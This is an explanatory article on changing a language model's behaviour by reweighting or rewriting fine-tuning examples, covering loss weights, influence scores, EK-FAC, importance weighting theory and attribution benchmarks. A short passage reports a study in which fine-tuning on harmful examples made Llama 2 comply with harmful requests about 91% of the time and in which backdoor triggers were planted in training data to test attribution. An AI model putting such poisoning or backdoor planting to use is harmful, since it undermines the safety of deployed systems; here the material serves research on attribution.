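# Reweighting and rewriting training examples to change a language model's behaviour

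## What it means to reweight or rewrite a training example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on pairs of an instruction and the response it should give. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers use SFT to teach a pretrained model to answer questions, keep to a format, decline dangerous requests and admit when a question has no reliable answer. The set of pairs is small compared with the pretraining text, but it would still take a lot of work to edit by hand. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models on 64,000 pairs.

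A developer who dislikes a model's behaviour can reweight or rewrite some of the training pairs and train again. Reweighting changes how strongly a pair counts in training and leaves its text as it is. Rewriting keeps the instruction and replaces the response. Suppose a model invents answers to questions that nobody can answer. The developer could reweight the data by counting the few "I don't know" pairs twice or by removing some of the pairs with invented answers. Or the developer could rewrite the invented answers as admissions of ignorance. Luo and colleagues applied both methods to the same examples and found that rewriting changed behaviour much more. The mathematics of a single training example partly explains why.

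### The loss and its weights

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the response it should produce. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the standard SFT loss is

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each term depends on the probability the model assigns to one response token, given the instruction and the earlier response tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

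The loss is summed over the response tokens only, and the prompt serves as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to write the reply, and a loss on the user's question wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) points out that this is already a choice of weights, with 0 for every prompt token and 1 for every response token, and proposes values in between.

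For a whole dataset, write $w_i$ for the weight of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ for its loss. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. Upweighting an example means giving it a weight above 1, and a weight of 2 has roughly the same effect as including the example twice. A weight of 0 deletes the example, which is also called filtering or removal. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of the field, Wu (2026) treats data selection and reweighting as separate families of technique, but in the loss, selection is equivalent to reweighting with weights of 0 or 1.

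A weight can also be negative, in which case training raises the loss on the example. This is called gradient ascent, and researchers use it for "unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget particular material. It is hard to control because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it indefinitely. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) warns of serious damage to performance on unrelated data, and *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) warns of catastrophic collapse. Because a negative weight only specifies what the model should stop producing, the second paper takes a step towards rewriting by adding "safe answers" for the model to learn while it unlearns the old ones.

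### What each lever does to the gradient

The gradient of an example, $g(x, y) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y; \theta)$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased a little. A training step moves the parameters against the weighted sum of these gradients. If a developer multiplies one example's weight by a factor $a$, the sum changes by

$$(a - 1)\, g(x, y).$$

Doubling adds one more copy of the gradient, deletion subtracts the copy that was there, and a weight of $-1$ subtracts two. Every setting of $a$ stays on the same line through parameter space. If the developer instead swaps the response $y$ for a new one, $\tilde{y}$, the sum changes by

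$$g(x, \tilde{y}) - g(x, y).$$

The first term is the gradient of the rewritten example. That example may teach something that appears nowhere in the original data, so its gradient can point in a direction that no reweighting of the existing examples would produce. The second term removes the original example, which is the same as setting its weight to zero.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) derived the same expression in a different way. They asked how a trained model's parameters would change if a small amount of weight moved from an example to an altered version of it, and found that the change depends on the difference between the two gradients. They note that this holds whether the input or the label is altered, and also for discrete data such as text, where there are no intermediate versions. Rewriting can therefore be studied with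 the same kind of analysis as reweighting. But it is a different intervention, and Luo and colleagues caution against treating it as a large amount of the reweighting that influence theory describes.

Rewriting an example can also change the gradient much more than reweighting it does when the model already predicts the original response confidently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the standard loss on a token with probability $p$ equals $(1 - p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. The gradient is therefore close to zero when the model predicts a token confidently. If each token in a response has a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and doubling the example's weight raises this only to 0.02. A replacement response whose first token has a probability of 0.01 starts with a factor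 of 0.99.

### A hundred unanswerable questions

Suppose the data contain 100 unanswerable questions, so similar that the model treats them as one. Ten have responses that abstain, meaning that they decline to answer because no reliable answer exists, and the other 90 have confident answers. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows in a lemma that, for a fixed context, the probabilities that minimise this kind of loss are the frequencies in the data. The best-fitting model therefore abstains on these questions 10% of the time.

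| Change to the data | Abstaining share of the total weight | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Delete 20 answering examples | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| Double the weight of the 10 abstaining examples | 20 / 110 | 18% |
| Rewrite 20 answering examples to abstain | 30 / 100 | 30% |

Weights alone can also reach 30%. The factor $w$ on the ten abstaining examples has to satisfy $10w / (10w + 90) = 0.3$, which gives about 3.9. Reaching 30% by deletion alone would mean removing 67 of the 90 answering examples. If none of the 100 examples abstains, the model abstains 0% of the time whatever the weights, but rewriting 20 examples would still bring the rate to 20%.

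Comparing gradients gives the same result. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of abstaining, set so that it abstains 10% of the time. Each answering example contributes a gradient of 0.1 towards answering, because the model already answers 90% of the time, and each abstaining example contributes 0.9 towards abstaining. Deleting 20 answering examples removes a total gradient of 2 towards answering. Doubling the weight of the ten abstaining examples adds 9 towards abstaining. Rewriting 20 answering examples as abstaining ones removes the 2 and adds 18, a total shift of 20 towards abstaining.

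Reweighting can still be useful, because applying a factor of 3.9 to ten examples takes almost no work, while somebody has to write the 20 new responses and get them right. The weakness of reweighting in this example is that it depends on good examples, which the data may not contain.

The toy example's main omission is generalisation between different prompts. Real questions differ, so a model can learn to abstain on the exact questions it saw but still invent answers to others, or it can overgeneralise and decline questions it could answer well. We can't tell from the arithmetic which will happen. The toy example also assumes that training continues until the model fits the data exactly, whereas Luo and colleagues made only one pass through theirs, and it ignores every other example in the mixture, many of which teach the model to be forthcoming.

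The frequencies in the data also don't translate smoothly into what users see. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put opinion questions to a model in the voice of various personas, 50 times for each combination of question and persona. In 57 of 100 combinations, the model gave the same response all 50 times. As the share of abstentions in its training data rises, such a model might never abstain at first and then switch abruptly. If a developer always takes the most probable type of response, none of the changes in the table has a visible effect, because abstention stays below one half in every row.

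### Influence scores

In the toy it is obvious which examples to change. In a mixture of 64,000 it is not, and the developer needs a selector, a rule that picks them. Many selectors come from training data attribution, a family of methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. The best-known is the influence score. It estimates how some chosen quantity $f$ would change if the weight of one example changed very slightly:

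$$\mathcal{I}_f(x, y) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, g(x, y).$$

The first factor, the target gradient, shows which parameter changes would raise $f$. To trace abstention, Luo and colleagues set $f$ to the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining responses on 300 held-out questions. The last factor is the gradient of the training example, and with the minus sign it is the direction in which extra weight on that example would push the parameters.

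The inverse of the curvature matrix $H$ sits between them. $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and Koh and Liang describe the inverse's role as the "resistance" of the other training points. An example moves the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them further would worsen the fit to the rest of the data, and it moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

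With this sign convention, a positive score means that more weight on the example is predicted to raise the target. (Koh and Liang score the loss on a test case, so their positive scores mean that the example makes the prediction worse.) Examples at the top of the ranking are called predicted-helpful, and those at the bottom predicted-harmful. These names refer to the predicted effect on the target behaviour, so a polite and accurate answer can be predicted-harmful for abstention.

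The score is a slope, so it is accurate only for small changes in weight. In the example of the 100 questions, the error grows quickly even though the model has a single parameter and is trained to a perfect fit. With the probability of abstaining as the target, the formula gives each abstaining example a score of 0.9 percentage points per unit of weight, and each answering example a score of minus 0.1. It correctly predicts that raising the weight of the ten abstaining examples by a tenth lifts abstention from 10% to 10.9%. If their weight is doubled, it predicts 19%, and the true figure is 18%. At a factor of 10 it predicts 91% and the true figure is 53%, and at a factor of 20 it predicts an impossible 181%.

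Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, list two further ways language models violate the formula's assumptions: the best-fitting parameters are usually not unique, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. On their account, the score instead approximates how the parameters would respond to extra weight on the example if a penalty kept both the parameters and the model's outputs close to their current values. They expect such scores to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training.

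For a model with a billion parameters, the curvature matrix is also too large to store, let alone invert, because it has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes $10^{18}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues, and later Luo and colleagues, therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

1. Treat each layer of the network separately and ignore the interactions between layers.
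2. Within a layer, replace the large matrix by two small ones. One summarises the inputs to the layer, the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each stand in for one of a trillion.
3. Keep the directions that the two small matrices pick out, but measure afresh how strong the curvature is along each, because multiplying the small matrices together gets these strengths wrong.
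4. Add a small constant to every strength, called damping, so that nearly flat directions do not blow up on inversion.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only to the multilayer perceptron layers. They found it about as accurate as the older iterative methods and far faster. Accuracy here means how closely EK-FAC computes the idealised score, and an accurately computed score may still not predict what happens when somebody changes the data and trains again.

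### Other selectors

Influence scores have many rivals, some of them much simpler.

- The gradient dot product multiplies the target gradient by the example's gradient and leaves the curvature out; the cosine version also ignores how long the gradients are.
- TracIn adds up such products over the course of training, and SOURCE approximates the training updates themselves.
- LESS ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of a few validation examples.
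- TRAK shrinks the gradients by random projection and uses a cheaper estimate of the curvature, from the same family as the one in TrackStar.
- Data Shapley takes a rule from cooperative game theory and divides the credit for a model's performance among its training examples.
- RepSim compares the model's internal representations of the example and of the query.
- BM25, a formula from search engines, looks only for shared words.
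- A probe is a small classifier on the model's internal activations that ranks examples by how strongly they register as, say, unanswerable.
- A judge model is another language model that reads each example and labels it.
- Some researchers simply take the examples with the highest loss or the largest gradient.

The choice of selector matters, and a more sophisticated one is not always better. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one, and tested how well the selectors found those documents. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found under 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the queries shared distinctive words with the documents.

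Much of the failure came from the shrinking gradient. The model often already predicted the tokens that carried a fact with confidence, so the standard loss gave them very low scores, and averaging over the document obscured what signal remained. When the team switched to negative log-odds and kept only the highest-scoring tokens, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. A poor result for "influence" may therefore reflect only one way of computing it. On a broader set of tasks, *DATE-LM* (2025) found that no attribution method performed best on every task, and in some applications an ordinary language-model classifier matched or beat them all.

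### Retraining and the random control

All of these scores are forecasts. To check one, a researcher has to change the chosen examples, train a model on the altered data and measure the behaviour $B$ (for instance the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains). For an intervention $O$ on a selected set $S$, the effect is

$$\Delta(O, S) = B(\theta_{O,S}) - B(\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

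where the baseline model trains on the unaltered data. This mixes two things, the power of the intervention and the skill of the selector. To separate them, the researcher applies the same intervention to an equally large random set $R$, preferably to several such sets, and subtracts. The difference, $\Delta(O, S) - \Delta(O, R)$, is the selection advantage.

A random control plays a different role in reweighting than in rewriting. Of the 100 questions, 10 have responses that abstain, so 20 examples drawn at random include two of these on average. Deleting those 20 leaves 8 abstaining examples out of 80, which is still 10%. Random upweighting also leaves the proportions unchanged, so any effect of reweighting in this example comes from the selector. Rewriting the 20 random examples to abstain raises the share that abstain to 28%, compared with 30% if the researcher carefully chooses 20 answering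 examples. Nearly all of that effect comes from the new responses, and a report of the 20-point rise without the control would wrongly credit most of it to the selector. A finding that rewriting beats reweighting is therefore little evidence of whether influence scores, or any other selector, found the right examples.

Comparing against a random set of the same size also controls for the side effects of deletion, since deleting either set shrinks the dataset and changes which examples share a training step.

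The other reason for caution is that training is partly random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that two runs on identical data can produce different models because the order of the examples or the starting parameters differ. The scores vary for similar reasons. *f-INE* (2025) found them inconsistent from one random seed to the next, and *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominated them and that the starting parameters were the larger source of it. If one retrained model abstains two points more often than its baseline, that is very weak evidence that the change to the training data caused the difference.

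Researchers can repeat the comparison over many seeds, or hold the randomness fixed so that only the data vary. *MAGIC* (2025) argues for the second approach when studying one particular model rather than the average outcome of a training recipe. *LoRIF* (2026) did both for the small language model GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, it compared a model trained on all the data with 50 others that each lacked one example, and all 51 models shared the same starting parameters and batches. This took 2,550 training runs on only 1,024 text sequences. That is impractical for models with several billion parameters, so researchers usually compromise in a way similar to Luo and colleagues, who started every run from the same base model, kept the order of the data fixed, and compared each selected set with several random ones. Fixing the order ensures that reshuffling did not cause a difference between two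 runs, but the same difference might not appear under another order.

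## Importance weights and influence scores in deep networks

In the example of the hundred questions, changing the weights had a permanent effect. The model treated the questions as identical, so it had to compromise between contradictory responses, and the weights determined the compromise. A large network can often avoid compromising. If it can tell all its training examples apart and fit every one, extra weight on an example only pushes the network to fit an example it would have fitted anyway.

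Researchers first ran into this problem with importance weighting, a much older use of reweighting. Statisticians use it when the training data differ in composition from the cases the model will be used on. Each example's weight is its kind's share of those cases divided by its kind's share of the training data. If dogs make up 5% of the training images but 50% of the images users upload, each dog image gets a weight of 10. This works well for small models, which can't fit every example, so the weights affect which errors they make.

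### How the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested networks that need not make errors. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected what share of the test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect then wore off, and for most of the ratios the final result was indistinguishable from unweighted training. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Models that shared their weights and differed only in their random starting parameters agreed slightly less, at 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise, so the two are not quite like for like.)

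When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the differences between weightings again faded. But the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also reports an effect early in training that later vanished.

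An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the importance weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, apparently did too. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, although developers often treat it as interchangeable with an L2 penalty. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about the L2 result because it means the strength of the importance weights depends on an unrelated setting. A developer who wants dogs to count ten times as much has no obvious way to choose the penalty that achieves this.

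Removing examples, by contrast, had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate for the missing images did not reverse this shift.

### Two points on a line

A model with two training examples is enough to show why. One example lies at $x = -1$ and is negative, the other lies at $x = +1$ and is positive. Logistic regression gives a point $x$ log-odds of $wx + b$ of being positive, so the boundary between the classes lies where this is zero, at $x = -b/w$. If the positive example has ten times the weight of the negative one, the loss is

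$$L(w, b) = 10 \log\left(1 + e^{-(w+b)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{-(w-b)}\right).$$

Once both examples are on the correct side of the boundary, the model makes no errors, but the loss is still above zero. It keeps falling as the slope $w$ grows, so training keeps raising the slope. When $w$ is large, each logarithm is almost equal to the exponential inside it, and the best bias for a given slope satisfies

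$$10\, e^{-(w+b)} = e^{-(w-b)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15.$$

The slope has dropped out of the answer. The tenfold weight is worth a fixed 1.15 in log-odds however long training goes on, while the slope has no upper limit. The boundary therefore lies about $1.15/w$ from the middle, and it drifts back there as training continues. (For the two smallest slopes in the table the approximation is poor, so those values come from the exact loss.)

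| Slope $w$ | Distance of the boundary from the middle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.06 |

At a slope of 1, the weights push the boundary past the negative example, so the model misclassifies it. At a slope of 20, the boundary is almost where it would be without weights. Keeping the boundary at 0.23 would then require a weight ratio of 10,000 to 1.

The drift is slow, though, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-w}$. Reaching a slope of 20 takes about $e^{15}$, or three million, times as many steps as reaching a slope of 5. The effect of an importance weight therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

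The effect of deletion does not fade in the same way. If the negative example is removed and $w$ and $b$ start at zero, they grow at the same rate and the boundary stays at $-1$, where the deleted example was. If the negative example is instead relabelled as positive, and both examples have equal weight, $w$ stays at zero, $b$ grows, and the model classifies every point as positive. Deletion is equivalent to a weight of 0 in the loss, but it differs from even a very small positive weight, because with any positive weight the boundary still has to put the example on the correct side.

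### Why the end point ignores the weights

The argument extends to many examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest examples. Copies of an example lie in the same place as the original, so they don't move that boundary.

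Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for linear models with any positive weights within fixed bounds. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, as slowly as in the two-point case. The weights change the constant in front of this rate but not the rate itself. Training approaches the limit faster if the larger weights fall on the examples nearest the boundary, so weights can still make a real difference to a model trained for a finite number of steps.

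Xu and colleagues also covered data that no straight boundary can separate, where the weights permanently determine part of the solution. The hundred identical questions are an extreme case, since no model can fit both "abstain" and "answer" to the same prompt. Real prompts differ in wording, so a large model trained for long enough could memorise which ones received an abstention. The weights would then lose their influence on its responses to the training prompts, and its responses to new prompts would depend on how it generalised from the memorised ones. Byrd and Lipton came close to testing this when they gave 5% of their cat and dog images the wrong label. The true classes were no longer separable, but the network could still fit every label in its finite training set, and the weights again had little effect.

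More sophisticated weighting schemes, such as raising the weight of whichever examples the model currently gets wrong, have the same problem, at least in linear models and very wide networks that train for long enough. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each training step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total movement is always some combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the data, so training reaches the same solution whichever weights are used.

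They checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, importance weighting and a method that adjusts the weights during training all converged on the same parameters. A weak L2 penalty did not change this. A strong penalty made the three methods reach different parameters, but it also kept the training loss from reaching zero. Zhai and colleagues proved that, in their setting, regularisation can make the example weights matter only if the model fits the training data less well. If the regularised model's training error can fall below some small $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the unweighted model by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

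### Where weights keep their force

Wang and colleagues disputed the conclusion that importance weights are incompatible with large networks, and attributed the problem to the loss function. Logistic-type losses, including the cross-entropy loss of language models, fall off exponentially as the model becomes more confident. With an exponential loss, a factor of 10 in weight produces only a fixed shift, which was 1.15 in the two-point example. Wang and colleagues replaced the tail of the loss with one that falls off like $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin, a measure of how confidently the model classifies an example correctly. With this loss, their formula for the end point of training gives a ratio of $\sqrt[3]{10}$, or about 2.15 to 1, between the two margins. The boundary then settles 0.37 from the middle and stays there, however large the slope becomes.

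Because of the cube root, the weights have to be much larger than classical statistics recommends. In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, a class that is ten times rarer than the other needs a weight of about 1,000. They kept training image classifiers after they reached 100% accuracy on the training data, and found that weights consistently helped with the new loss but had little effect with cross-entropy. The weighted new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. This demonstrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't help a developer who fine-tunes a language model with cross-entropy, the standard loss. Stopping early also improved the weighted results under both losses, and plain cross-entropy was a strong baseline after the team discarded examples of the larger class until the classes were equal in size.

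Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common classes by step 40, the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the data represent it. Suitable weights make the distinctions equally strong, so the model learns them at about the same speed. Weighted and unweighted training still eventually reach the same solution.

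Weights also keep their force in models too small to fit the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of retraining only the last layer of a large network. They derived the weight $\rho$ on the rarer of two classes that makes the error rates equal. If $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rarer and the commoner class, and $\delta$ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples, then for a squared loss and idealised data

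$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The first term is the conventional weight. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, the conventional weight is 4. The formula gives 7 with 0.2 inputs per example and 121 with 0.39. At 0.4 or above, no weight makes the error rates equal. In two image datasets, Stromberg and colleagues also found that the rarer class needed a larger weight when there were more inputs per example. In their theory, weighting works better than discarding examples of the larger class. Byrd and Lipton found the opposite, but their networks were large enough to fit all the training data.

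### One pass through the data

All of the results in which weights lose their effect concern models that train until they fit the data, so they do not by themselves explain why reweighting has weak effects in fine-tuning that makes one pass through the data. Luo and colleagues made a single pass through their 64,000 examples, whereas BERT needed over 100 passes before the differences between its weightings disappeared. If anything, the work on early training suggests that weights should matter most in short runs. The theorems also require every weight to stay above zero, so they do not cover deletion and cannot explain the failed deletions in the language model OLMo 3.

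The closest parallel in short fine-tuning runs is that the gradient shrinks on responses the model already predicts confidently. This affects individual examples from the first step, whereas the maximum-margin argument applies only once the model has fitted the whole dataset.

The developer may also have changed the wrong examples. In that case, a weak result points to a problem with the method that selected them, and the question is whether influence scores predict the effects of retraining.

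### What influence scores estimate

By 2021, two groups had tested influence scores on deep networks by comparing the scores' ranking of training examples with the ranking from leaving examples out and retraining. The correlation was low and depended considerably on the training settings.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch between influence scores and the effect of retraining to five sources. Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the score describes a small move away from the trained ones. Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The network has usually not finished training. The formula extrapolates linearly, and the solver computes it only approximately. The first three sources mattered most in nonlinear networks. Better numerical methods therefore can't close the gap, because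 the score is a fairly good estimate of a different quantity.

Bae and colleagues called this other quantity, the response under a penalty, the proximal Bregman response function, and Grosse and colleagues later used it to interpret the scores. It can still help find mislabelled or unusually important examples in a particular model. But a developer who deletes 1,000 examples and retrains from the base model makes a much larger change, from a different starting point and without the penalty. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes for a badly behaved curvature matrix also move the score further from the leave-one-out effect that people assume it measures.

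### Why the forecasts go stale

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence scores and were able to repair four. For example, the scores do not need a loss with a single minimum, and a developer can leave out unstable directions in the curvature matrix. The fifth assumption, which they could not repair, is that a small change in the training examples' weights produces a small change in the final parameters.

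Let $d_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters after $t$ steps to the weight of one example. At each step, with learning rate $\eta_t$, example gradient $g_t$ and curvature $H_t$, it changes according to

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta_t\, g_t - \eta_t H_t\, d_t.$$

The middle term is the direct effect of the example. The last term appears because the parameters have already moved, which slightly changes the gradient of every other example. TracIn, which selects examples by summing gradient products over training, leaves out this last term, so its scores don't depend on the order of the training steps, even though real training does.

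The last term shrinks the disturbance where the loss curves upwards (positive curvature) and amplifies it where the loss curves downwards (negative curvature). In one image network, Schioppa and colleagues measured curvature as low as about $-5$. If the curvature stayed at that value and the learning rate were 0.01, the disturbance would grow by 5% per step, to about 130 times its original size after 100 steps. A curvature of $+5$ would shrink it to less than 1% of its original size over the same 100 steps. Real training is less regular than this, but in their experiments the parameters did diverge faster than linearly, and the scores' predictions became less accurate as training went on. This happened even with the order of the data and all other randomness held fixed, so it is a separate problem from the noise between random seeds.

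They concluded that influence scores predict the result of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that people had wrongly used them to predict the result of full retraining. They applied this by taking a few extra gradient steps on influential examples to correct individual errors in language and vision models. Supervised fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, but one pass over 64,000 examples in batches of 64 still takes 1,000 steps, and it isn't clear how reliable the predictions are over that many steps.

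### Underestimated removals

Influence scores can understate the effect of removing training examples as well as overstate it. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that the scores tend to be too low when a model has about as many parameters as examples or more, even in logistic regression.

Linear regression shows most clearly why the score underestimates the effect of removing an example. The score divides the example's gradient by the curvature of the whole training loss, but removing the example also removes the curvature it contributes. If $h$ is the example's share of the curvature, known as its leverage, the true effect is $1/(1-h)$ times the prediction. The average leverage equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 100 examples and one parameter, the correction is about 1%. With 50 parameters, a typical example has a leverage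 of 0.5, and the true effect is twice the prediction. Rubinstein and Hopkins rescale each score by this factor and add up the rescaled scores for the removed set. Rescaling takes little extra computation and made the scores considerably more accurate on their datasets.

The rescaling adjusts each example's score separately, so it doesn't help when the removed examples all resemble one another. For the hundred questions, the score predicts that deleting 67 of the answering examples will raise abstention from 10% to 16.7%. Rescaling changes the prediction to 16.8%, but the true figure is 30%. Each deletion makes the remaining abstentions a larger share of the data, so later deletions raise the abstention rate more than earlier ones, and a sum of individual scores cannot reflect this.

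### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three influence methods on Llama 2 and Mistral, two 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and compared the influence methods with RepSim, the selector based on internal representations. Two of the influence methods, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate the curvature in different ways, and the third is a gradient product without curvature.

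In one task they mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was one of the 20. The harmful examples matter as a group, since fine-tuning on them alone raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama 2 from 0.24% to about 91%, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on benign examples alone. In another task, the top-ranked example had to belong to the same category as the test case, such as the same emotion or the same type of grammatical change. The last task used backdoors, which are trigger phrases planted in the data, and the top-ranked example had to contain the same trigger as the test case.

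| Task | Influence methods, Llama 2 | RepSim, Llama 2 | Influence methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10–21.2% | 96% |
| Emotion, 5 categories | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% | 35.5–43.8% | 92.2% |
| Grammar, 10 categories | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54.1% | 100% |
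| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 5 triggers | 26–42.6% | 100% | 16.3–20% | 95.7% |

When 8% of the data is harmful, a random choice is right 8% of the time, and all three influence methods did worse than that on Llama 2. The table does not show how many harmful examples RepSim missed. On Mistral with 8% harmful data, its first choice was right 96% of the time, but its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples, so a developer who wanted to change all of them would have missed most.

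Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The curvature approximations contain unavoidable errors at this scale. A fine-tuned model may not have converged, so the formula may be evaluated at the wrong parameters. They think the most fundamental problem is that the scores are based on changes in the parameters, which do not necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour.

Their results don't clearly show how much each explanation contributes. LiSSA and the plain gradient product gave almost identical figures in most tests, which suggests that the curvature correction had very little effect there, whether or not it was accurate. The shrinking gradient that Yu and colleagues described may also have contributed. The test also favours RepSim, which looks for similar content, because Li and colleagues assumed that the influential examples are those that share a category or a trigger with the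 test case. They did not check this by removing individual examples and retraining. The poor scores are therefore good evidence that these influence methods are bad at finding examples of a given kind, but weaker evidence about whether changing the top-ranked examples would change the model.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested part of this assumption. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, and found the sentences in the pretraining text that contain it. They trained one GPT-2-style model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences, then kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Those cases are direct evidence that the removed sentences, as a group, taught the first model the property. Finally, they checked whether influence scores ranked the same sentences highly.

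The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical properties included reflexives that must match their subject ("the boy hurt himself") and words such as "anymore" that need a negation. To separate the property from the rest of the sentence, the team also scored matched pairs of correct and incorrect sentences and ranked the training sentences by the difference in influence. They compared a gradient similarity score, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC) with a baseline of BM25 word matching.

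The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. How often they did depended on the property, the size of the model and the method. This result is more favourable than that of Li and colleagues and has better evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from much smaller models and from pretraining instead of fine-tuning. The comparison between the two models is also somewhat noisy, because they started with the same parameters but saw their data in different orders.

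A sentence that lacks the property may still be correctly ranked high. Sindlinger and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models learned a rare construction from related ones after researchers had removed every direct instance, although another experiment found no such transfer. If a model can learn from indirect evidence, the examples that remain after the obvious ones are deleted may be enough to teach it the behaviour again. This is less of a problem for rewriting, because a developer can make a relevant example show the desired behaviour even if the original did not.

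## Relabelling influential examples in classifiers

The idea of rewriting influential examples comes from work on classifiers. A classifier outputs a label such as "cat" or "dog", so rewriting an example means changing its label. Koh and Liang's formula for moving weight from an example to an altered version of it already covered relabelling. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, built a method on the formula and compared it with deleting examples.

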